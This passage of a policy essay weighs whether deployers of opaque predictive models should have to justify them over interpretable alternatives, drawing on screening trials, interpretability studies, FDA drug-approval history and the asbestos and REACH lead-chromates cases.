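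This is close to the strongest test evidence a deployer could offer. The researchers randomly assigned women to each kind of screening, so existing differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. They also tested radiologists and software together, as hospitals would use them, and counted cancers that screening had missed. Most women would reasonably care more about these results than about reading the software's calculations.

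The trial gives hospitals a good reason to use AI in screening, but it compared AI with no AI, not an opaque system with an interpretable one. Under a strict justification rule, the deployer would still have to show that no interpretable system does as well, which may be easier for images than for data in tables.

### Why few systems have such evidence

Trials like this need many people and a lot of time. Suppose a parole board wants to show that a new model reduces rearrests from 30 to 29 percent. It would need about 33,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Wisconsin's corrections department would take more than two years to complete that many COMPAS assessments. It would then have to wait another two years to see who was rearrested, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

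Developers therefore usually test on old records, which have gaps that a trial can avoid. A lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans, and a court that keeps someone in jail never learns whether he would have offended if released. In screening, by contrast, doctors can examine suspicious tissue and follow up the women who got a clear result.

The public may not even see the weaker evidence. Michigan, for example, did not explain its forecast for its new prisoner classification system. A deployer who wants test results to replace interpretability should at least publish the method, the test population and the results for different groups.

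### What tests miss

Test results apply to the conditions of the test. For example, a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. The network would have passed a test on further records from the same hospitals. But if doctors had used it to decide who could go home, they would have withheld the care that had kept these patients' death rate low.

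Defenders of testing reply that the network correctly predicted who would die under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question. They are right, and a trial of the new use would probably reveal the danger, but patients might die during it. An analyst who could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk could spot the problem before the trial, if she had some medical knowledge.

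Shortcuts in the data cause a similar problem. The network that relied on the word "portable" in X-rays could do well in one hospital and fail in another that labels its images differently. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity in medicine is a problem insofar as it undermines efforts to ensure that a model works beyond the original data and to help clinicians and machines decide well together. On this view, a hospital could accept an opaque model if it could achieve both aims another way, for example with repeated tests at several hospitals.

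Tests also measure how often a system is wrong without identifying the people affected. If a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims with 98 percent accuracy, about 2,000 people get a wrong decision. Better tests might make that estimate more precise, but they wouldn't help any of these people prove that their own claim was decided wrongly. To contest a refusal, a claimant needs to know what counted against her. Proven reliability is therefore a weaker defence of opacity when a state imposes a decision than when a doctor offers a diagnosis the patient can reject.

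### Is interpretability the right goal?

Some philosophers think the demand for interpretability is a mistake. *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical feature provides it. It adds that people usually want interpretability as a means to other aims, such as justification or non-discrimination, which they can often pursue directly. For example, a regulator worried about discrimination could compare loan refusal rates across races for applicants who were equally likely to repay.

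The first point is another reason for a law to state what people must be able to do with a model. A requirement such as "an applicant can recalculate her own score" is precise enough to test. The second point is convincing for aims that depend on overall results, like equal refusal rates, but less so when the aim is to let someone check the reasoning in her own case. It is hard to see how she could do that without following the calculation.

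Another objection is that human decision-making is opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. A judge's stated reasons may rationalise a hunch, much as a post-hoc explanation may not match a model's calculation.

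In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that opaque AI is as transparent as people, but denies that this makes it acceptable. Human reasoning is hidden, but it works in similar ways from person to person, and we have long experience of how it goes wrong. Opaque AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. They may also discriminate in new ways that people haven't learned to look for.

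Hill's reply is stronger for new, general systems than for a fixed credit model, which is in one way more stable than a loan officer because it always gives the same file the same score. But if a model used throughout the bank misjudges seasonal income, every branch will refuse the applicant, whereas she could try another officer if a single loan officer made that mistake.

Another problem with the double-standard argument is that it compares the opaque model with human judgment, while a justification rule compares it with an interpretable model. If an interpretable model predicts equally well, it doesn't matter that a judge's mind is as hard to read as a neural network, because the court can use something clearer than either. The argument becomes relevant when no such model exists and the choice is between an opaque model and unaided human judgment.

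### Do people make better use of readable models?

A readable model helps only if people can use what they read, and older experiments give reason to doubt that they can. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate flat prices with the help of a model whose formula only some of them could see. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's output. But people who could see the formula were worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake about an unusual flat, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

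Bell and colleagues found a similar result for public policy in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They measured how well people could anticipate a model's output or identify its most important input. People did about as well with black boxes that came with explanations as they did with interpretable models.

Post-hoc explanations are no easier to use. Krishna and colleagues cite research in which even data scientists did not understand interpretability tools well enough to find faults with them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, however, that an approximate explanation can still give clinicians a working understanding of a system, make the clinician and the AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

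The experiments count against the idea that a visible formula makes every user more careful. They are weaker evidence about defence lawyers and auditors, who have a reason to look for errors and can spend days on one model. They also suggest comparing models on more than accuracy, because doctors could treat patients better with a less accurate model that they knew when to overrule than with a more accurate one that they followed blindly. A deployer should therefore also compare the decisions that people make with each model, as the Swedish researchers did for screening with and without AI.

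### What each substitute is good for

Post-hoc explanations are most useful to the people who build and inspect models. In *Position*, Biecek and Samek (2024) distinguish explanations that help experts question a model from explanations that justify its decisions to users, and argue that researchers have neglected the first kind. A developer can use several methods, treat each result as a lead, and check it by changing the data or retraining the model. A false lead wastes an afternoon of her time, but an applicant who relies on a false explanation may spend a year paying off the wrong debt.

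For applicants, the most useful explanation after the fact is a counterfactual that the lender has checked by running the model. It can show them one way to get a different decision next time, provided the model hasn't changed. It doesn't establish that the refusal was justified, because the lender may have chosen it from many possible ones.

Tests are the right way to decide whether a system is good enough to use, whether it beats existing practice, and whether it treats some groups worse than others. Interpretable models need them too, since a rule that everyone can read may still predict badly. A good trial can largely replace interpretability in cases like cancer screening, where patients mainly want a correct answer and doctors can later find out whether it was correct. But it can't replace interpretability for a prisoner or benefits claimant who has to show that the decision in her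 own case was wrong. An explanation chosen by the deployer isn't an adequate substitute either, so for these decisions the deployer still needs a good reason to use a model that the person can't check.

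## What does drug approval require a seller to prove?

Drug law lets doctors use treatments that nobody can explain, but it keeps a new drug off the market until the seller proves that it is safe and effective. Drug approval is therefore a strong precedent for requiring proof before use, but it poses a problem for people who object to opacity itself.

### How the burden moved to the seller

The first general federal drug law in the United States, passed in 1906, let companies sell a medicine without first telling the government anything about it. According to Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, the government had to prove that a drug's label was false and misleading before it could take the drug off the market. A 1912 amendment covered false promises of a cure, but only if the government could prove that the seller meant to defraud buyers. Proving that a remedy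 was worthless wasn't enough, because the seller might have believed in it. In one case, the government took a former shirt salesman to court for selling a weed extract as a diabetes remedy and showed the jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found for the salesman.

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. More than 100 people died, and Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, credits the disaster with hastening a law that Congress had debated for years. The 1938 Act put the burden of proof on manufacturers, who had to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not act on an application in time, the application took effect automatically and the manufacturer could sell the drug.

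Congress reversed that default in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects in Western Europe. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market. The 1962 amendments forbid a company to sell a new drug until the FDA has approved it, and they require "substantial evidence" that the drug is effective. The thalidomide scandal was about safety, but Senator Estes Kefauver had already held hearings on the poor science behind many drugs' claims of effectiveness, and the scandal gave Congress the chance to act.

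### What counts as proof

Congress defined "substantial evidence" mainly by the kind of evidence a company must provide, rather than by a level of confidence. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) quotes the definition, which calls for "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Such experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from these investigations that the drug, used as its label directs, will have the effect the label claims.

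An investigation is well controlled if it can separate the drug's effect from natural recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation. Companies therefore need a comparison group, a fair way of assigning patients to it, precautions against bias such as not telling patients which treatment they are getting, and a reliable measure of the result. They can compare the drug with a placebo, no treatment, another dose or another drug, and sometimes with past patients.

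A seller can't use doctors' opinions to prove that a drug works. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court found that Congress had regarded physicians' beliefs as "treacherous", however fervently held.

Much of the evidence for predictive models would fail this test. A judge's confidence in a risk score is the same sort of belief. A good AUC on old records shows that a model ranks people well, but not that using it improves anyone's decisions.

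The FDA also approves a drug for particular uses. By analogy, a developer who had proved that a score helps to assign prisoners to programmes would need separate evidence before selling it for sentencing. However, doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses without first proving anything to the FDA. A close copy of drug law would therefore put the burden of proof on developers and leave deployers largely free of it.

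### Drugs that were already on sale

In 1962 the market included about 4,000 drugs that the FDA had cleared only for safety. They are the nearest precedent for opaque models already in use. Congress gave their manufacturers two years to produce evidence of effectiveness, and the FDA then had to withdraw approval of any drug that lacked it. Congress exempted some products that had never needed an application, as long as their composition and labelling stayed the same.

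The FDA asked expert panels from the National Academy of Sciences and National Research Council to review the drugs. According to the Supreme Court, the panels evaluated about 16,500 claims, and 70 percent lacked substantial evidence. Only 434 of the 4,000 drugs, or about 11 percent, were effective for everything their makers claimed.

Karst (2016), in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, reports FDA figures that look better because they count any drug found effective for at least one use. By 1984, some 2,225 of about 3,400 products had met that standard, leaving roughly a third without a proven use. Some of those drugs may have worked. The panels' ratings, which appear in a regulation on the Chan Robles website, included "probably effective" and "possibly effective", but a manufacturer with the burden of proof must show more than that.

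The Supreme Court case was about Lutrexin, which its maker, Hynson, recommended for premature labour and threatened miscarriage, among other things. The FDA had told Hynson before 1962 that its studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims, but cleared the drug anyway because the law then covered only safety. When the panels asked for proof that the drug worked, Hynson sent a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The FDA later withdrew approval without a hearing. The court held that the agency could refuse a hearing to a company that offered no evidence of the required kind, but most justices thought Hynson had offered enough to get one.

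The FDA also applied each finding to similar products, and it estimates that there were about five of them for every drug it had cleared. In *USV Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Weinberger* (1973, reproduced by Justia), the Supreme Court agreed that copies were subject to the new standard, because otherwise their makers could have kept selling drugs of unproven value. A regulator could likewise rule once on a risk score that many counties use.

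The review took far longer than Congress had planned. Mintz (1969) reported that Upjohn sued when the FDA moved against Panalba, one of the company's most popular products, which the panels had judged hazardous. The FDA did not make its final decision on Syntest, a hormone combination for menopausal symptoms, until May 2026 (Lachman Consultants, *After 50 Years FDA Finalizes DESI Notice*, 2026). The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* page lists five proceedings still open, and the agency lets companies sell those drugs in the meantime.

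These manufacturers carry the burden of proof but profit from every year without a decision. Deployers would also benefit from delay under a rule that required them to justify opaque models already in use, unless the rule set a date by which they must stop using any model that nobody has justified.

### Proof without a known mechanism

The drug statute lists the grounds on which the FDA must refuse an application. They include inadequate safety tests, poor manufacturing controls and a lack of substantial evidence of effectiveness, but not a lack of knowledge about how the drug works.

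The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970 without a known mechanism. In 1998 it approved modafinil, which helps people with narcolepsy stay awake, with a label that described the mechanism as unknown. It approved levetiracetam for epilepsy in 1999, about five years before researchers identified the brain protein the drug binds to.

A convincing mechanism is not enough for approval either. *Failure of investigational drugs in late-stage clinical development* (2016) followed 640 new treatments in late-stage development. Of these, 344 failed, 57 percent of them because they were not effective enough. Many of the theories behind these drugs must have been wrong or incomplete, since companies rarely pay for late trials without a plausible theory and some encouraging early results.

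Drug law therefore supports only part of the justification rule. It is a good precedent for keeping a high-stakes model out of use until someone has proved that it works, but that requirement would apply to interpretable models as well. It doesn't support a special burden on opacity, because a developer with a good enough trial would meet the standard even if nobody could understand the model. A company also doesn't normally have to show that no better drug exists. It can win approval by beating a placebo, whereas a strict justification rule would require an opaque model to beat the best interpretable one.

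The precedent is also much less favourable to secrecy than to complexity. The current statute, govinfo's *§ 355. New drugs*, requires an applicant to give the FDA full reports of its investigations and to disclose what the drug contains and how it is made. The FDA can approve a drug without anyone understanding how it works, but not if the company refuses to tell the agency what is in it. Drug law therefore doesn't support a vendor that keeps its formula from the regulator as well as from defendants.

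### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

A known mechanism can still reduce the other evidence a company needs, and recent changes have made knowing the mechanism more valuable. The FDA generally read the 1962 law as requiring two successful trials, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, and it has often done so. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market after a single pivotal trial, meaning a trial that serves as the main basis for approval.

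In February 2026, Prasad and Makary, then senior FDA officials, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would become the norm. They count knowledge of a drug's mechanism as one form of confirmatory evidence, and say the FDA may ask for more trials if the mechanism is "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific".

In its draft guidance of June 2026, the FDA gives a statistical reason for this. A trial usually has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a useless drug, but the share of passing drugs that are useless also depends on how many useless drugs were tested. Suppose that half of 1,000 drugs work, and that a trial detects 90 percent of those. Then 450 effective drugs and 12.5 useless ones pass, so less than 3 percent of the drugs that pass are useless. If the drugs' mechanisms are poorly understood and only a tenth of the drugs work, 90 effective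 drugs and 22.5 useless ones pass, so 20 percent are useless. Requiring a second successful trial would reduce that share to below 1 percent.

A regulator could likewise require two independent tests for an opaque model where an interpretable model needs one. This would be fair only if opaque models fail in new places more often than interpretable models with the same test results. The X-ray network that relied on the word "portable" shows how that could happen, but a few striking cases don't establish how often it does.

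The FDA has gone further for treatments tailored to a handful of patients with a known genetic fault. Randomised trials may be impossible for these patients, so an understanding of the disease and the treatment partly replaces trials. Prasad and Makary proposed this "plausible mechanism pathway" in 2025, and the agency issued draft guidance in February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

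These changes could also shift part of the burden of proof to the FDA. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the agency may now have to justify asking for a second trial. But the June guidance is a non-binding draft and doesn't change the statute. In STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, legal experts said the agency may not be free to abandon the two-trial standard altogether. Prasad and Makary have since left, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that Sara Brenner will return as acting commissioner when Kyle Diamantas departs.

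### The cost of waiting for proof

Prasad and Makary estimate that a single pivotal trial costs between $30 million and $150 million. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 amendments had cost patients more than they saved. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the United States in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman calculated that without the law the number would have stayed near its old level. He also studied how sales of new drugs changed over time, reasoning that doctors soon stop prescribing drugs that don't work, and concluded that few of the earlier drugs had been useless. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug spending.

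At about the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that British doctors got many useful drugs years before American doctors did. This delay became known as the "drug lag".

Critics replied that the number of new drugs also fell in Britain in the 1960s, though by less, so the amendments probably explain only part of the American decline. The review of older drugs supports a stronger reply, because if 70 percent of manufacturers' claims lacked good evidence, a fall in the number of new drugs may not have been much of a loss. Peltzman's use of sales figures is also questionable, because sales reflect doctors' beliefs about a drug, which Congress had decided not to rely on.

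The drug lag still did real harm, and Congress and the FDA have since relaxed the rule. From 1992, companies paid fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and by 2002 the agency aimed to finish new drug reviews within ten months. In 1992 the FDA also formalised accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign such as tumour shrinkage, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then confirm the benefit. Companies must also report harmful reactions after a drug goes on sale, since trials are usually too small to reveal rare ones.

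A regulator could give models similar provisional approval. A hospital might use an opaque model for a year based on tests with old records, provided that it then compared patients' outcomes with and without the model. Monitoring would work less well in criminal justice, because courts can't observe what the people they jail would have done if released.

Peltzman's argument is weaker for models than for drugs when an interpretable model predicts about as well as the opaque one. A patient who can't get an unproven drug may have no other treatment, but a lender who can't use boosted trees can use an explainable boosting machine (EBM) and lose very little accuracy. The argument is stronger when the opaque model is much more accurate, because people then get worse predictions while the developer gathers its proof.

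### An FDA for algorithms

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a new federal agency on this model because he expected criminal law and injury lawsuits to handle complex algorithms badly. The agency would sort algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm. It could keep dangerous ones off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective, and could require disclosure or restrict how people use them. Tutt suggests a scale from "white box" algorithms, which are fully predictable, to black boxes, which are hard to predict or explain. Opacity would therefore affect how closely the agency examined a product, but would not by itself keep the product off the market.

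The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, was more cautious in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It valued drug approval partly as a way to make companies produce information they would otherwise have no reason to collect. But it concluded that the approach suits some parts of the AI supply chain better than others. A drug has a stated use, so the FDA knows which effect to look for. A recidivism score also has a stated use, but a general-purpose model that can both write letters and screen job applicants doesn't.

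Drugs also stay the same after approval, while developers retrain their models and deployers change the score at which they refuse a loan or detain a defendant. Developers would put off repairing known faults if every update needed a new trial, but if no update did, they could get one version approved and sell another. The FDA already faces this problem with medical software and lets makers get some planned changes approved in advance.

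Even a model that never changes can become less accurate when the people it scores change. It may also fail in a new place, because arrest records depend on how the local police work. Most drugs, by contrast, act in much the same way on patients in Florida and Wisconsin. A national agency could establish that a model had worked somewhere, but a corrections department would still need to test it on its own population.

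## How do chemical rules make users prove that no safer alternative exists?

A company can win approval for a new drug without showing that no better one exists. But the European Union may require anyone who wants to keep using one of the most hazardous industrial chemicals to show that nothing safer would do the job. American law put the burden on the government instead, and the history of asbestos shows that this made a large difference.

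### Asbestos and the agency's burden

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) allowed the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict or ban a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk". The EPA had to establish the risk and then choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began work on asbestos in 1979. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 the agency banned most products containing the mineral, whose dust causes lung cancer and other diseases. The EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, and would cost $450 million to $800 million.

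Manufacturers challenged the EPA's asbestos ban and won in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that asbestos is toxic but held that the EPA had not justified a ban. The statute listed possible measures, from warning labels to total prohibition. The court said the agency should have started with the mildest, worked out the costs and benefits of each, and shown that nothing short of a ban was enough. The EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation.

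The judges also objected to the cost. By the EPA's own figures, the whole ban would cost roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved, but the ban on asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76 million. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, and the agency had counted only the lives saved over thirteen years. It argued that later benefits justified the cost, but the court rejected this argument because the EPA could have estimated those benefits and hadn't. Because the EPA carried the burden of proof, the missing estimates counted in favour of asbestos.

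For products that had no substitute, the EPA had promised exemptions to companies that could show they needed one. This would have put the burden on users, much as European law does now. The Fifth Circuit also held that the agency couldn't use these exemptions to lighten its own burden.

After the ruling, only new uses of asbestos remained banned, according to the EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered TSCA a "dead letter" because the EPA had failed to ban even asbestos.

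In 2016 Congress removed the law's "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. The EPA must now also review existing chemicals on a schedule and make a finding about each new one before it goes on sale. In 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. But the EPA still has to establish that an existing chemical poses an unreasonable risk.

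A law like the original TSCA would do little about opaque models. Before a regulator could ban a secret recidivism score, it would have to show that the score was unreasonably dangerous and that warnings, audits or human review would not be enough. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's written warnings about COMPAS resemble the labels at the bottom of TSCA's list. The regulator would also need evidence held by the vendor, which has no reason to provide it.

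### Registration and authorisation in Europe

The EU adopted its main chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), in 2006. *EU REACH regulation* (Ranger, 2026) explains that companies that make or import chemicals must find out how hazardous they are and enter the results in a central database. In general, they must do this before they sell a tonne or more of a substance a year. This process, called registration, does not require companies to show that they need the chemical.

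That further duty applies to certain "substances of very high concern", such as chemicals that cause cancer. Once the EU has put a substance on the authorisation list, nobody may sell or use it after its "sunset date" without an authorisation or an exemption. A company that applies at least eighteen months before that date may keep selling or using it until it gets a decision.

There are two ways to get an authorisation. The applicant can show that it adequately controls the risk, but this is not possible for some substances, including carcinogens with no known safe level of exposure. Otherwise it must pass the test in Article 60(4), which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021) sets out:

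1. The social and economic benefits of the use must outweigh the risks to health and the environment.
2. There must be no suitable alternative.

A company must meet both conditions. Suppose a paint maker earns €10 million from a toxic pigment that causes €1 million of harm. The company meets the first condition because the benefit exceeds the harm, but it fails the second if a safer pigment would work. A regulator that only weighed costs against benefits might let the company keep using the toxic pigment.

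The European Commission must decide whether an alternative is suitable by considering whether the alternative would reduce the overall risk and whether it is technically and economically feasible for the applicant. Two expert committees of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) advise the Commission after a public consultation in which rivals can describe their products. Any authorisation has a review date.

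An alternative may exist but not be feasible for a particular company. According to ECHA, such a company can still get an authorisation if the benefits outweigh the risks, but it must submit a plan for switching to the alternative.

### The lead chromates case

Lead chromates are bright, durable yellow and red pigments used on bridges, warning signs and road markings. The EU put two of them on the authorisation list because they can cause cancer and harm reproduction, with a sunset date in May 2015. In November 2013, DCC Maastricht applied to keep selling them for six uses. It said that these uses needed the pigments' technical performance and that no suitable alternative existed.

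During the public consultation, however, one participant said that under certain conditions there were alternatives on the EU market for all six uses. Two member states and Norway reported that nobody used lead chromates in their yellow road paint, and one of those states had prohibited this use 20 years earlier. Sweden argued that several countries had almost entirely phased the pigments out and that there were "plenty of alternatives", according to EVISA (2019), a chemistry news site.

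Even so, 23 member states voted for the authorisation and three against, with two abstaining. The Commission granted it in September 2016, on condition that customers used the pigments only where nothing else could perform as they needed. They had to provide detailed proof that they needed the pigments by June 2017. Sweden asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

The General Court did so in March 2019. It held that the applicant must show that no suitable alternative is available, and that the Commission must check this for itself. If the Commission still has real doubts after examining all the evidence, the applicant has not met its burden of proof and the Commission must refuse permission. In this case, the Commission had given permission before asking for the missing evidence.

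The Commission appealed, arguing that this standard was impossible to meet because scientific assessments are never completely certain. In February 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that applicants do not need absolute certainty. The Commission may grant an authorisation if only negligible uncertainty remains after a thorough examination, but it had not met that requirement for lead chromates. The condition that customers use them only where necessary did not really restrict their use, because it only repeated the legal test.

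The Commission also said it had treated an alternative as unsuitable if it performed any worse than lead chromates. The judges doubted that the decision relied on this threshold, but said it would have been unlawful if it had. The purpose of REACH is to replace dangerous substances, and requiring replacements to perform at least as well would often prevent this.

Sweden's victory almost left DCC Maastricht with fewer restrictions. Because the company had applied in time, it could have kept selling the pigments under the transitional rules if no valid decision was in place. The original decision had capped annual sales at 2,100 tonnes of one pigment and 900 of the other, and its authorisation for two of the six uses had since expired. The Court of Justice therefore kept those limits in force until the Commission made a new decision. By then, more than seven years had passed since the application.

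### Applying the test to opaque models

The authorisation test translates quite directly into a justification rule:

| Chemical authorisation | Opaque models |
|---|---|
| Listed substance | Opaque model |
| Function of the substance, such as marking roads | Task, such as ranking loan applicants by risk of default |
| Suitable alternative | Comparator (an interpretable model) |
| Technical feasibility | Performance within the margin |
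| Economic feasibility | Affordable cost of building and running the comparator |
| Lower overall risk | Less harm from wrong decisions and from decisions people can't contest |
| Plan for switching | Timetable for moving to an interpretable model |
| Review date | Date when permission ends unless the deployer justifies the model again |

Whether a safer alternative exists can depend on how the applicant describes the function. Perhaps only lead chromate will do if a paint has to match its exact shade and heat resistance, but several countries had made road lines visible without it. A lender could likewise define its task as reproducing the scores of its current neural network, and every interpretable model would fail. The regulator should define the task as predicting who will repay, because that is what the lender needs to know.

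By the court's reasoning about zero thresholds, a rule meant to replace opaque models must require users to accept some loss of performance, though the court didn't specify how much. Rudin's proposed ban sets this margin at zero. Under that ban, a lender could justify an opaque model on FICO's home-equity data if the test were large enough to confirm the model's tiny lead over the explainable boosting machine (EBM).

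A rival can bring a safer pigment to the consultation, but a suitable interpretable model may not exist until someone trains it on the deployer's data. Outsiders without that data can't easily show that an alternative exists, which is a reason to make the deployer look for one. The search can take little effort, because an EBM is quick to train.

Authorisation is a closer precedent than drug approval in several ways. Applicants must compare the substance with alternatives, whereas a drug company can often compare its drug with a placebo. Authorisation also covers products already in use and sets a deadline for their users to apply. Both the makers and the users of a chemical can apply, so the burden can fall on the equivalent of a deployer. Proving that the substance works well isn't enough, just as showing that a black box is accurate wouldn't be enough for a deployer.

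The analogy fails at an earlier stage, because the EU lists a substance only after the authorities have identified a serious hazard. Lead chromates are toxic in any paint, whereas opacity is at most a source of risk. It can hide errors and discrimination, but an opaque model may make few errors and treat groups equally, and the AI in the Swedish breast-screening trial helped radiologists find more cancers. REACH therefore does not support making deployers justify every opaque model merely because something might be wrong with it.

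Lawmakers could make the analogy fit by listing particular uses of opaque models after gathering evidence of harm in each. The case for listing is strongest where the opacity itself causes the harm, as when a benefits claimant can't find out what counted against her. For other uses, registration may be the better precedent, because it would make deployers disclose test results and the alternatives they tried, without presuming the model is dangerous.

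### Precaution and its risks

REACH cites the precautionary principle as a reason for controlling substances of very high concern. Under the weak form of the principle, which governments endorsed in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

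The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacks the strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that precautions carry risks too, so a principle that forbids any step that might cause serious harm also forbids the precaution. If a regulator keeps a drug off the market until it is sure the drug is safe, patients may die of the disease it treats. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear guidance only because people notice some dangers, often those of new technology, and overlook others. He accepts the weak version and supports special precautions against catastrophes.

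The judges in the asbestos case made a similar objection. The EPA expected banning asbestos in brakes and similar products to account for most of the lives saved. But a study it had commissioned from mechanical engineers could not establish whether substitutes would be safe in cars designed for asbestos brakes, and the agency did not estimate how many people might die in extra crashes.

A justification rule could do the same kind of harm. The Swedish trial's results suggest that if hospitals could not use AI in breast screening until they had ruled out every interpretable alternative, screening would miss about 67 more cancers for every 1,000 women with the disease.

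Defenders of precaution have replied by narrowing the principle. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits it to cases where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, some options could end in disaster, and people care little about gains beyond what caution would guarantee. The narrower principle avoids Sunstein's paradox but hardly helps with credit or recidivism scores, because researchers can estimate their error rates.

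Daniel Steel gives a more useful answer in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He requires consistency, meaning that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it because of the precaution's own harms. A lender that replaced a black box with an EBM on FICO's data would give up almost no accuracy, so this precaution easily meets the requirement. A ban on AI in breast screening would probably fail it, because missed cancers are as serious as the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

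Article 60 contains a similar safeguard, since the Commission must ask whether switching would reduce the overall risk. Leaving the burden on critics can also cause harm, as when workers went on breathing asbestos dust after the EPA lost its case for lack of evidence. Sunstein's objection is a good reason to count the harm done by a justification rule, and perhaps to allow provisional use where going without a model is dangerous, but it doesn't show that critics should carry the burden.

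### When the replacement is no better

Regrettable substitution means replacing a hazardous substance with another that turns out to be as bad. The most likely replacement for asbestos pipe was PVC, whose production involves vinyl chloride, a human carcinogen. The EPA admitted that making either kind of pipe might pose the same cancer risk to an individual, but it never properly compared the two.

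Europe has had a similar problem with chromium trioxide, which companies use to plate metal. It belongs to a family of carcinogens called chromium(VI) compounds, and a company that loses access to one may switch to another. In 2024 the European Chemicals Agency told the European Commission that other chromium(VI) compounds were widely used, sometimes for the same purposes as chromium trioxide. The agency has since worked on a single restriction covering thirteen chromium(VI) compounds, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium* (2026).

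A deployer could make the same kind of switch by replacing a neural network with boosted trees subject to one mild constraint, or with a simple formula that it keeps secret. Either replacement might satisfy a badly written law, but people still couldn't follow it. Lawmakers could cover every model that fails a practical test, such as whether an applicant can recalculate her own score, just as the EU is dealing with a whole family of compounds.

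A readable replacement can also do more harm than the model it replaces. A linear model, for example, predicts credit-card default much less well than an EBM. A lender that hurriedly adopted the linear model would refuse more people who would have repaid, or lend to more who wouldn't. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that a very short rule can also hide the strengths of disadvantaged applicants.

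The Fifth Circuit suggested a sensible way to divide the work of checking substitutes. The EPA did not have to find and test every substitute, but once someone produced credible evidence that the likely replacements were harmful, it had to compare the harms. Under a justification rule, a deployer who says that an interpretable model would be unfair to some group should likewise have to produce test results for that group. The regulator would then have to weigh those results against the harm from opacity.

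### What authorisation costs

Applying for authorisation costs about €200,000 per use, according to Speciality Chemicals Magazine's *ECHA*, which summarises the agency's study of 2010 to 2020. Of 54 chemicals subject to authorisation, about half were no longer in use, and companies used 97 percent less of the rest. Some of this decline might have happened anyway, as it did with lead chromates in countries that gave them up early. Still, much of the effect seems to come from companies that switch without ever applying. The study put the benefits of authorised uses at almost 20 times the remaining health risks.

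That ratio depends partly on what applicants choose to report. ChemSec's *Lost at SEA*, a critique by an environmental group, cites ECHA's finding that in 75 percent of the first 100 opinions, applicants had overestimated the benefits to society. They tended to count their own lost profits and jobs. ChemSec objects that such analyses often leave out the companies that sell alternatives, which may gain the business the applicant loses. A bank's estimate of what it would lose without its opaque system would need the same scrutiny.

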